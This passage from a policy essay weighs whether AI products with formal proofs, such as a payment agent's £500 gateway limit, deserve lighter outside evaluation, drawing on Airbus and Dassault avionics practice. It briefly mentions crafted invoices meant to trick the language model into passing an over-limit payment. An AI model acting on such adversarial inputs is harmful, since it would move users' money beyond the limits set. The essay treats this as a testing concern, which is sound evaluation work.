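The company is right that one large group of tests is unnecessary. Nobody needs to write thousands of invoices designed to trick the model into getting a £501 request through the gateway, because the proof covers all of them, even if the company replaces the language model. The proof supports the claim that no single request through this gateway can exceed £500, provided that the currency units match. That guarantee is useful, but the buyer still needs an outside evaluation.

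### Should provable designs get lighter evaluation?

Supporters of lighter evaluation can point first to cost. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software. If writing and reviewing the tests for one function takes two days, testing the roughly 3,265 functions that Airbus proved would take about 30 person-years, mostly spent looking for mistakes that the proofs had already excluded.

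Companies also need a reason to build provable designs. Dassault Aviation used proofs to check that the flight-control software in its Falcon jets can handle abnormal inputs. Setting up the proofs took about a month of one person's work, as much as the manual analysis they replaced, so Dassault saved no time on the first release but about a month on each later one. A regulator who also demanded the old analysis would remove that saving. Airbus's history suggests that such incentives matter, since Souyris and colleagues report that every formal technique Airbus had introduced by the time of their report counted towards certification.

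The third argument is secrecy, since outside evaluators may need source code or a model's weights and may produce a list of weaknesses that somebody could steal. A proof about a small component lets a company disclose less. But Common Criteria evaluators already examine confidential designs and code at level 4 and above, so secrecy is a better reason to control evaluators' access than to skip evaluation. None of the checks on the payment agent requires the language model's weights.

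Opponents of lighter evaluation reply that a company chooses which theorem to prove. If a proof exempts a product from testing, the easiest course is to prove something narrow and describe it broadly, as the payment company did. Moy and Ledinot, who support replacing tests with proofs, write that errors in systems already in use tend to be in the requirements rather than the code. An exemption for the whole product would remove the outside checks most likely to find those errors. It might also encourage designers to remove safeguards, as KINDI's designers did because of a false lemma.

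Lighter evaluation can also undermine the confidence meant to justify it. In conservative Bayesian inference, a high prior probability that a system has no faults can replace a great deal of testing. But somebody has to justify that prior, and lighter evaluation may leave out some of the evidence for it, such as outside reviews of the specification and the boundary.

Lighter evaluation is easier to justify when the property is small and simple to state, one component enforces it, anyone can rerun the proof, and mistakes are easy to reverse. A function that reads a status register fits this description well. Lighter evaluation is harder to justify when people disagree about what counts as harm, an attacker would benefit from a gap, or the first failure could be a disaster. Screening DNA orders meets all three of these conditions, even if the proof is good.

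Airbus got its savings by dropping particular tests for particular functions, without an exemption for the whole aircraft, and it recorded which functions had proofs and which had tests. Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that using proofs does not change what a company has to show about the finished code. AI regulators could apply the same rule. A company would have to name each test it wants to skip and the theorem that covers it, and publish the theorem's assumptions. It would lose the exemption if it changed the component without rerunning the proof.
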